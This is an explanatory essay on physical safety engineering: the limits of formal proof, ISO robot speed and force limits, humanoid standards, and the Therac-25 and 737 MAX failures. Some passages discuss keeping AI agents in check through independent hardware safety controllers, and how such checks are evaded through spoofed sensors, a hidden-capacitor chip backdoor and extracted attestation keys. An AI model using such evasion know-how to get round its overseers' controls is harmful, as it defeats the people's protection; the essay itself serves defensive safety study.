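An engineer might prove that the program in the warehouse door's separate safety controller signals the relay to open within ten milliseconds whenever the force reading passes 100 newtons. If the relay's contacts have welded shut, or the sensor has come loose and reads 40 newtons when the force is 200, the motor keeps pushing even though the proof is still correct.

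An inexact model can still be useful if someone can bound its error. If a proof limits the force to 100 newtons in the model, and tests show that the real door's force always stays within 5 newtons of the model's prediction, 105 newtons is a sound limit under the tested conditions. But such a bound covers only effects that appeared in the tests. Nobody would have thought to measure the influence of Thompson's unconnected cells before finding that they mattered.

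### The case for provably compliant hardware

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose extending proof to the physical world through *provably compliant hardware*, which could be proved to meet a formal specification. For example, a graphics processor might refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a proof that it obeys certain rules. DNA synthesisers and drones would have similar checks. A processor might also run only within a permitted area, or need a steady supply of digital tokens that a regulator could cut off.

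Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but a complete checker for the Metamath proof system takes about 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, and would need to trust only the checker and the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good enough at theorem proving for this to work. That part of their forecast has held up well, since AI systems now produce long, computer-checked proofs of very hard theorems.

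They also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. But a missing proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation, and the real machine may be more restricted than the axioms. The opposite case is more dangerous, because a valid proof gives no protection if the machine does something that the axioms rule out.

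Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge much of this in a list of unsolved problems. Engineers would have to bound the error whenever they approximate a physical system as a computation. Tamper detection would ideally come with a proof that it catches every physically possible attack. Sensors need special care because someone could hack a camera and alter its video. Tegmark and Omohundro also cite a chip with a hidden capacitor. Each use of a rare instruction adds a little charge to the capacitor, and enough charge opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic would not rule out this attack, because the capacitor isn't part of the logic.

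They build on existing technology such as Intel's SGX, which they give as an example of secure hardware, but the TEE.fail researchers have since extracted its attestation keys. A proof that adopted Intel's threat model would not have covered that attack.

### Objections and replies

Critics point out that engineers already use formal verification and know how little of the physical world it covers. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it to check the design of a navigation computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check covered the computer's logic but not transistor defects or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

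The more ambitious proposals would also require models that nobody can build. To prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful, someone would have to predict what any sequence could do to a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares this requirement to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

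*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems the weakest of the objections. Supporters of provable safety reply that known physics already covers everything that happens at ordinary energies, and neither Thompson's circuit nor the accidental radio broke any known law. The difficulty is that engineers design chips using simplified models suited to each job, not the fundamental laws, and leave generous margins to suppress whatever the models omit.

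A better reply is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary machines, because they can design a machine to be easy to verify, as they already do with parts of processors. Some supporters also limit the goal to protecting infrastructure, for example by proving that a chip won't leak its keys to a specified class of attackers. This is much more plausible than proving that an AI will never cause harm, because the requirement is easy to state and most of the relevant behaviour is digital. But it also guarantees much less. The specified class of attackers is a threat model, and it can leave out the attack that matters, just as a security certificate can.

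The AI itself is harder to include in the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that anyone can easily verify a large neural network, so they want AI to rewrite what the network has learned as ordinary code with a proof. They concede that an AI may have to be as capable as a human to do this for its own network, and some researchers think that by then it would be too late. Alternatively, they propose that a second AI examine the network and extract the code, but in 2023 such work still relied mainly on people using hand-crafted techniques. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety, partly because people who used verified software instead of general-purpose AI would be at a competitive disadvantage.

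Even with a perfect proof, a buyer would need to know that the delivered machine matches the one the proof describes. Attestation can identify the code that the machine loaded, but it can't rule out that the factory added a capacitor. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to protect the manufacturing process, track each device afterwards and design hardware that is easier to inspect. Critics expect that the inspections would have to be intrusive and continuous, and they warn that inspectors with that much access would themselves be a security risk.

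## Speed and force limits on industrial robots

Factory engineers set limits on a few quantities that matter for injury, such as a robot arm's speed and the force of its push, rather than trying to prove that the arm will never hurt anyone. They add equipment that stops the arm at those limits and estimate how often that equipment will fail. The approach is decades older than AI agents, but it applies well to them.

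### From the planner to the motor

Suppose an AI agent controls an arm that packs boxes beside a human worker, and it decides to put a box on a shelf.

1. The agent's planner chooses a target position for the gripper.
2. Motion software turns the target into a path, which is a list of angles for every joint, a few milliseconds apart.
3. A drive at each joint compares the planned angle with the measured one and adjusts the motor's current to close the gap.
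4. Meanwhile, a separate safety controller reads the joint sensors and works out the gripper's speed and position. It estimates force from the motor currents or from torque sensors in the joints.
5. If any value passes its limit, the safety controller stops the arm, cutting power to the drives if necessary. The planner cannot overrule it.

A robot arm can stop in three ways. In a category 0 stop, the drives lose power at once and the brakes halt each joint as fast as possible, so the arm may leave its planned path. A category 1 stop keeps the power on for braking and removes it once the arm is still. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the arm has stopped, and the safety controller checks that the arm stays in place.

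A robot's speed limit has to be lower than the speed that would do harm, because the arm cannot stop instantly. If the arm starts from rest and a faulty command accelerates it at 5 metres per second squared, it reaches a limit of 0.25 metres per second after 50 milliseconds. If the controller takes another 20 milliseconds to react, the arm is moving at 0.35 metres per second by then.

The company that installs the robot, called the integrator, usually sets the limits. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) lists two of the four presets on the UR10e, an arm made for work near people. The second strictest allows 0.75 metres per second and requires the arm to stop within 0.3 seconds and 0.3 metres. The loosest allows 5 metres per second and gives the arm up to one second and two metres to stop.

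### How often the limit may fail

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task (ISO, 2025). Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. She led the committee's earlier work on robots used beside people and is employed by the maker of the UR10e.

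A related standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. The level depends partly on the rate of dangerous failures, meaning faults that prevent the function from working when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Example from ISO 10218:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| b | 3 to 10 in a million | Minimum for the weakest robots |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | Emergency stop |
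| d | 0.1 to 1 in a million | Protective stop, reduced speed |

The examples for levels c and d are defaults from Part 2, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A designer can depart from them after a more thorough risk assessment. The emergency stop button probably has a lower default than the protective stop because a person has to press it and it only supplements the automatic protections.

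Most robots used to need level d with a category 3 architecture, in which no single fault disables the safety function. This usually means two channels, each with its own sensor and way to stop the arm. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the 2025 edition also accepts level d with a dangerous failure rate below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. A manufacturer can then use a single channel that the machine tests at intervals.

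That rate is one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous running. Across 10,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, it still allows

$$10{,}000 \times 4{,}000 \times 4.43 \times 10^{-7} \approx 18$$

failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because a person also has to be in the way while the arm is doing something dangerous.

Redundancy helps only if the channels fail independently. For illustration, suppose each of two channels fails dangerously at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, and the robot detects any single fault within an hour. The chance that both fail independently in the same hour is $10^{-10}$. But if 2% of failures have a shared cause, such as an overheated cabinet or the same software bug, the channels fail together at a rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, 2,000 times as often. At 5%, the rate is $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, and the robot misses the target.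 Adding a third identical channel would do little to reduce these shared failures.

The new edition has looser requirements for Class I robots. Their moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms, and they can't exceed 250 millimetres per second or push with more than 50 newtons, even with every safety function switched off. Because these limits are physical, level b is enough for the robot's own safety functions. The integrator may still need a higher level for the whole application. Ferraro and colleagues point out that a level b robot stop in series with a level c gripper stop gives level b at most.

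### Sharing a workspace

ISO (2025) dropped the term "collaborative robot" from Part 1 of ISO 10218 because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a drill. Only an application can now be called collaborative. People often use the older term for a light, rounded arm and assume that it is safe to work beside. ISO 10218 now incorporates most of an earlier specification on the subject, ISO/TS 15066, and offers three main protections.

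The simplest method is a monitored standstill. The robot stops when a person enters its space and stays under power, and the safety controller triggers a further stop if the robot moves. The robot and the person take turns working in the space. Ferraro and colleagues note that the new edition no longer counts this as a collaborative capability, though it remains a safety function.

*Speed and separation monitoring* lets the robot move while a person is nearby, as long as it can stop before they meet. Scanners or light curtains measure the distance, so the robot needs no fence. Leaving aside some details, the minimum distance is

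$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d + C,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's, $t_r$ is the reaction time, $t_s$ is the stopping time, $d$ is the stopping distance and $C$ allows for measurement errors and outstretched arms. Designers commonly assume that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the stricter UR10e preset gives

$$1.6 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \approx 1.0 \text{ metre}$$

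before adding $C$. The loosest preset gives about 4.3 metres, which is more room than many workshops can spare.

*Power and force limiting* allows contact between the robot and a person but keeps it below the level that causes pain. The integrator therefore needs to know how fast the arm can move before a collision would exceed the permitted force.

### Deriving a safe contact speed

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the calculation in full. Treat the robot as a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, the body part as a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness $k$. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed, $u$. Momentum is conserved, so

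$$u = \frac{m_R v}{m_R + m_H}.$$

The kinetic energy lost by that moment is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)u^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \text{where } \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

This $\mu$ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The spring has absorbed the lost energy, and a spring pressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within $F$:

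$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

It makes no difference whether the two then bounce apart, because the force has already peaked.

The permitted forces come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. ISO/TS 15066 allows twice these forces for contact of under half a second, except on the head and face. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's limits. The specification calculates the robot's mass, $m_R$, as half the mass of the moving parts plus the mass of the load. The UR10e's moving parts weigh about 30 kilograms, so $m_R$ is about 15 kilograms with an empty gripper.

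A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, which makes $\mu$ 0.577. With the brief-contact limit of 280 newtons,

$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.577 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 1.35 \text{ metres per second}.$$

For the chest, $\mu$ is 10.9 kilograms and the limit is 0.54 metres per second. If the body part is trapped against a table or wall, it can't recoil and behaves like an infinitely heavy object. $\mu$ then equals the robot's full 15 kilograms, and the sustained limit of 140 newtons applies.

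| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted force, brief contact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Permitted force, sustained contact | 140 N | 140 N |
| Stiffness | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| Effective mass | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Speed limit if free to move | 1.35 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| Speed limit if trapped | 0.13 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

A free hand can tolerate a faster robot because the hand is light and the robot's arm pushes it aside. If the hand is trapped, the speed limit must be ten times lower. That is below the limit for the chest, because the hand is stiffer than the chest.

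### Where the calculation is crude

Zanella and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for sustained contact, but its calculation still assumes that a trapped body part can recoil. This gives a speed limit of 0.67 metres per second for the hand, compared with 0.13 if the hand cannot recoil. They recommend the stricter calculation wherever a person could be pinned. Part 2 of the new ISO 10218 keeps the old limits.

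The wording of the specification adds another factor of two. The paper *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), named after the specification it examines, identifies two definitions of brief contact. One depends on whether the body part can recoil, and the other also depends on how long the contact lasts. Under the first, the 280-newton limit can never apply to a trapped hand. If only duration matters, that limit applies for the first half second, and Svarny and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 0.26 metres per second on that basis.

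Using half the arm's weight as the robot's effective mass is also an approximation. It is usually too cautious but sometimes not cautious enough, because an arm is harder to push back in some postures and directions than in others. The permitted force also depends on the contact area, so doubling the area doubles the permitted speed and a narrow bracket on the gripper lowers it.

Simple speed caps can't replace the calculation either. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the final draft of Part 2 as treating any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, but that is nearly twice the limit just calculated for a trapped hand. Even a Class I robot could exceed a limit, because its 50 newtons is the force of a steady push, not an impact. By the same formula, the heaviest permitted arm at full speed would hit a free-moving face with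 about 105 newtons, which is above the limit of 65.

Svarny and colleagues compared the formula with 2,250 measured collisions involving two collaborative arms and one conventional industrial arm. In some cases, an arm moving at four times the calculated speed stayed within the force limits. Soft padding cut the peak force by about 40% when the struck object could move. The type of stop and the direction of impact also mattered, so they recommend measuring the forces on the installed robot. The formula gives a reasonable first estimate, but it can be very inaccurate or much too cautious.

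Caution also slows robots down. If a robot can't tell which part of a person it might hit, it has to assume it will hit the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a Franka Panda, a light research arm, would then be limited to 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 where it could trap someone. A robot that could reliably recognise an arm or torso that was free to recoil could move more than ten times as fast. But its safety would then depend on the recognition system, which is often a neural network and much harder to certify than a speed sensor.

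### Limiting a controller that nobody understands

The contact formula does not depend on how the robot chose its movement. The safety controller measures only the result, so it treats commands from a hand-written program, a neural network or an intruder the same way. Engineers can retrain the network without changing the small program that enforces the limit. This is a big advantage over approaches that require people to predict or explain what a learned policy will do.

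Robots run by language models need this kind of protection because a dangerous instruction may not look dangerous. A robot asked to clear a table quickly might sweep a glass towards someone, even if neither the request nor the plan contains a harmful word. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey safety research on AI systems with bodies in *From bits to atoms*. They conclude that text-based guardrails alone don't check whether an action respects the robot's physical limits or its surroundings. False signals to a robot's laser scanner or satellite receiver can also cause unsafe movement without triggering checks on the text. They recommend checking plans for physical feasibility and adding hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands during execution. The survey makes a good case for independent limits, but it doesn't measure how many injuries they would prevent.

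Repeated stops are a nuisance, so researchers also build limits into the control software. A *safety filter* changes each command as little as possible to keep the robot within its limits. An *energy tank* gives the controller an energy budget, such as two joules, and deducts the energy the controller puts into the arm. When the budget runs out, the controller can't add more. Zanella and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned, by reinforcement learning, to do its task within such a budget. They warn that a budget set too high has no effect, and that even a modest amount of energy is dangerous if the robot releases it all at once. These methods depend on software and often on an accurate model of the arm, so they supplement the separate safety controller but don't replace it.

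The safety controller can work without information about the agent's policy, but the policy can make the controller's assumptions false. If an agent picks up 12.5 kilograms, the most a UR10e can lift, $m_R$ rises from 15 to 27.5 kilograms and the speed limit for a trapped hand falls from 0.13 to about 0.10 metres per second. A safety controller still set for an empty gripper would let the arm move about a third too fast. A conventional robot handles the same part all day, so the integrator can enter the part's weight once. An agent that chooses what to pick up may change the validated application.

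The kind of object a robot carries can matter more than the object's weight. A push of 140 newtons spread over one square centimetre is near the threshold of pain for a hand. The same push through a knife edge touching a hundredth of that area produces 100 times the pressure. Pressure limits cover sharp edges in principle, but no practical speed makes a bare blade safe to bump into. A cup of boiling water can scald someone without exerting any noticeable force. According to ISO's summary of the standard, Part 2 does not cover dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, or places open to the public. For a robot controlled by an agent, the safest measure is often to keep dangerous objects out of the robot's reach.

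A working scanner can also miss a person because of dust or a reflection, and a second identical scanner may miss the same person. The required failure rate covers only equipment faults. It doesn't cover blind spots in the layout, limits that someone entered wrongly, or limits that people remove or widen, as they did with the Therac-25 radiation machine and the Boeing 737 MAX.

### When stopping is dangerous

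This arrangement assumes that a stopped robot is safer than a moving one, which is usually true of an arm bolted to the floor. But a gripper that loses power may drop a heavy part, and a stopped arm may leave someone pinned. Robot makers therefore use brakes that close when power fails and provide a way to move the arm by hand without power. The new standard also requires a normal stop for everyday use, and this stop should not release the load.

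A humanoid robot on two legs has to keep working to stay upright. If the safety controller cuts the power, the robot falls. Take a hypothetical humanoid 1.7 metres tall that weighs 60 kilograms, and suppose that it topples stiffly, like a uniform pole. It lands with

$$mg\frac{h}{2} = 60 \times 9.81 \times 0.85 \approx 500 \text{ joules},$$

and its head hits the ground at $\sqrt{3gh}$, or about 7 metres per second. At the permitted force of 280 newtons, the spring model of a chest stores only about 1.6 joules. A person underneath would not absorb all 500, and a robot that crumpled would land more gently, but the difference is enormous.

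The robot could crouch or kneel before losing power, much like a category 1 stop. But its balancing software would have to keep working during the emergency, perhaps after the fault that caused the stop. That software, which is complicated and may itself be learned, would become part of the safety function, so the humanoid would lack the separation that makes the robot arm easy to certify. Keeping people out of reach of a fall avoids this problem but removes much of the reason for having a humanoid work beside them.

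*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, including how robots cope with falls and hardware failures. Cybersecurity and standards received less attention. Existing standards leave a gap. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for service robots does not apply to factories.

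The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap. It covers industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It does not cover homes or public places. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so it still had to pass further drafts and votes before publication. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. That timetable suggests publication in 2028. A second part will cover installation, as Part 2 of ISO 10218 does for robot arms.

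China is developing its own rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes an August draft plan to write those standards by 2028, covering safety, testing and performance. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), also from Xinhua, reports that on December 2 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including one for mechanical safety and one for electrical safety. Both are still proposals to write standards. Meanwhile, China aims to have the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026.

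## Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX: a limit removed and a limit widened

The safety calculations for a robot arm assume that its limits stay where the engineers set them. But a new version of a machine can lose a limit, or get a looser one, while people still rely on what they knew about the old version. This happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, in the 1980s and with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, in the 2010s. Neither used AI, and investigators documented both cases in detail.

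### A beam that needed something in its way

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with an electron beam. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam and the electrons hit the patient directly. For deeper ones, the beam struck a target that turned it into X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the textbook *Safeware*.

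A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off there. The main danger was that the beam would fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

The earlier Therac-20, based on a machine that had worked without a computer, guarded against this with mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks, so the same program moved the turntable and checked its position.

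AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors, even though the program had replaced the interlocks. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$ and the wrong type of beam at $4 \times 10^{-9}$, without justifying either figure.

### Six overdoses

AECL installed 11 Therac-25 machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed six overdoses from lawsuits, letters and government files. A typical single treatment delivered about 200 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation).

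| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
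| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer |

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the program missed any change the operator started and finished. One part of the program read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, but another part kept the X-ray settings for the beam.

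The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. In the March accident it showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments measuring the dose. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second burst. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken.

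The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass through its set-up routine, and because a byte returns to zero after 255, every 256th pass skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command during one of those passes, and the beam came on with the mirror still in its path.

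Testing was unlikely to find this. If each command falls on a random pass, the chance that 50 trials all miss the fault is

$$\left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{50} \approx 0.82,$$

or 82%, and each trial would also need the turntable to be in the wrong position.

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton accident but suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It redesigned the switches and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The hospital in Yakima later said that this claim was one reason it did not suspect an overdose in December 1985. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton accident too, although nobody can now establish which error was responsible.

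### The fault that only blew fuses

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same problem in a Therac-20. The university used the machine for teaching, and whenever a new class began, its fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that students were making unusual corrections at the keyboard, which triggered the same software error as in Tyler. The protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance on the older machine.

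This shows why a good record on the old machine was poor evidence about the new one. Let $s$ be the chance that the software sets up a dangerous beam during a treatment, and $h$ the chance that the interlocks then fail to stop it. The chance of an overdose is

$$sh \text{ with the interlocks,} \qquad s \text{ without them.}$$

Suppose the software would overdose one patient in 10,000 ($s$) and the interlocks would fail to stop one overdose in 10,000 ($h$). The older machine would then overdose one patient in 100 million, and nobody would expect to see an accident. Without the interlocks, the same software would overdose one patient in 10,000. Whatever the real numbers, a clean record can show only that the product $sh$ is small. To learn about $s$, AECL would have needed to know how often the interlocks had acted, and the blown fuses in Chicago were a record of that. Similarly, a robot's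 clean record behind a separate safety controller is little evidence that its planner would be safe without one.

The Therac-25's early record was also misleading. Leveson points out that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. Some of the code came from earlier machines, which may have added to AECL's confidence. But Leveson and Turner write, "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

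### Restoring the hardware protection

After the Tyler accidents, AECL first wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape its switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL then proposed software corrections and a new circuit that would shut off the beam independently. These changes were still not in place when the second Yakima accident happened, and an AECL manager said they would have prevented it.

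The FDA then decided that software alone could not make the machine safe, and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. From February to August 1987, AECL advised hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, at the request of American and Canadian regulators. The final plan had more than 20 changes, including a circuit that cuts the beam after one excessive pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote afterwards that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new protections would prevent another catastrophe. His claim is much more credible than the claim that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude, because it does not depend on having found every error.

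Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any single cause. AECL also had no proper way of following up accident reports, and its staff told the Tyler hospital that they knew of no other overdoses. Leveson and Turner do draw one engineering lesson, that designers should keep the standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Three decades later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

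### What MCAS moved, and why

The Boeing 737 MAX is a version of an airliner that regulators first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines to save fuel, and mounted them further forward and higher because the 737 sits low to the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In one test manoeuvre, a tightening turn at high speed, the control column has to resist smoothly as the pilot pulls it back, but on the MAX the resistance slackened.

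Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot's column moves a different surface, the elevator, which is hinged to the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer turns far enough, it can overpower the elevator, so pulling back on the column no longer raises the nose.

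A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board the planes. In both, a faulty sensor gave a high angle-of-attack reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, when the wings lose lift. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees.

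The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees may have looked less alarming than it was. The force on the stabilizer is roughly proportional to its angle times the square of the aircraft's speed, so 2.5 degrees at half speed has about the same effect as 0.6 degrees at full speed. But a stabilizer that has turned 2.5 degrees stays there as the aircraft accelerates, so its effect grows.

The fullest technical account of what Boeing assessed is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine aviation authorities from outside the US. The panel found that Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which had only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and regulators certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel saw no documented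 safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment needed no update.

The change also altered what protected the aircraft from a false activation. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

$$4 \times 0.27 \approx 1.1 \text{ degrees},$$

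which Boeing expected pilots to handle easily. At the same rate, slower responses have very different results under the two limits.

| Time before the pilots respond | Movement with a 0.6-degree limit | Movement with a 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 7 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.9 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The old limit stopped the software after about two seconds whatever the pilots did, but the new one let it run for more than nine seconds, so stopping it sooner depended on how quickly the pilots reacted.

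JATR found no studies to support the four-second figure. It came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". It adds that Boeing never told the FAA, its customers or their pilots about this result.

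### One sensor and repeated activation

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. MCAS reset when the pilots corrected the trim with the electric switches on their control columns. Five seconds after they stopped, it could activate again if the sensor still reported a high angle.

Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, on the assumption that the pilots would fully undo each before the next. If they undo $r$ degrees each time, the stabilizer is out of position after $n$ rounds by

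$$n\,(2.5 - r) \text{ degrees}.$$

If the pilots undo the full 2.5 degrees each time ($r = 2.5$), the error stays at zero and Boeing's reasoning holds. If they undo only 1.5 degrees each time, the error reaches 4 degrees after four rounds, so a limit on each activation no longer limits the total. Pilots could switch off the electric trim, but they then had to turn a wheel by hand, which became harder as the aircraft flew faster or went further out of trim.

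The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them, so a single fault could set it off. JATR traces part of this oversight to the way regulators certify a modified aircraft. They examine what has changed and whatever the change affects. The sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, so the procedure did not require regulators to examine how the sensors affected MCAS.

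Boeing's analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. Boeing had rated the worst sensor failure, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives wrong readings, as catastrophic. Because no rating is worse, it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a much more likely failure, wrong readings from one sensor, far more dangerous. Wrong readings also set off several alarms at once, which could distract pilots from the trim.

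According to the House committee, some Boeing engineers questioned in 2015 whether MCAS should rely on one sensor, and in 2016 whether pilots could counter repeated activation. Colleagues did not investigate the concerns thoroughly and sometimes dismissed them. The project's chief engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

### What the certifiers were told and what they assessed

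Both investigations found that the FAA's specialists did not understand MCAS when they certified the aircraft. They explain this differently.

JATR mainly describes a failure of process. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the information was scattered among many documents and disconnected groups. The certification plans never described the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw that part of Boeing, which had about 1,500. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

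The House committee, whose Democratic staff wrote its report, also found intent. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests approved the plan. On March 30, 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved the redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed.

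Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to regulators and customers by name and described it as new. This is partly compatible with the committee's position, since a regulator can know that a system exists without knowing how far it can move the stabilizer. The documents seem to support the committee on motive, at least for the employees at the 2013 meeting, though no senior managers attended.

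JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules when they decided that the MAX could be certified as a modified 737, but it warned that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe. The committee likewise considered two crashes of a compliant aircraft clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed.

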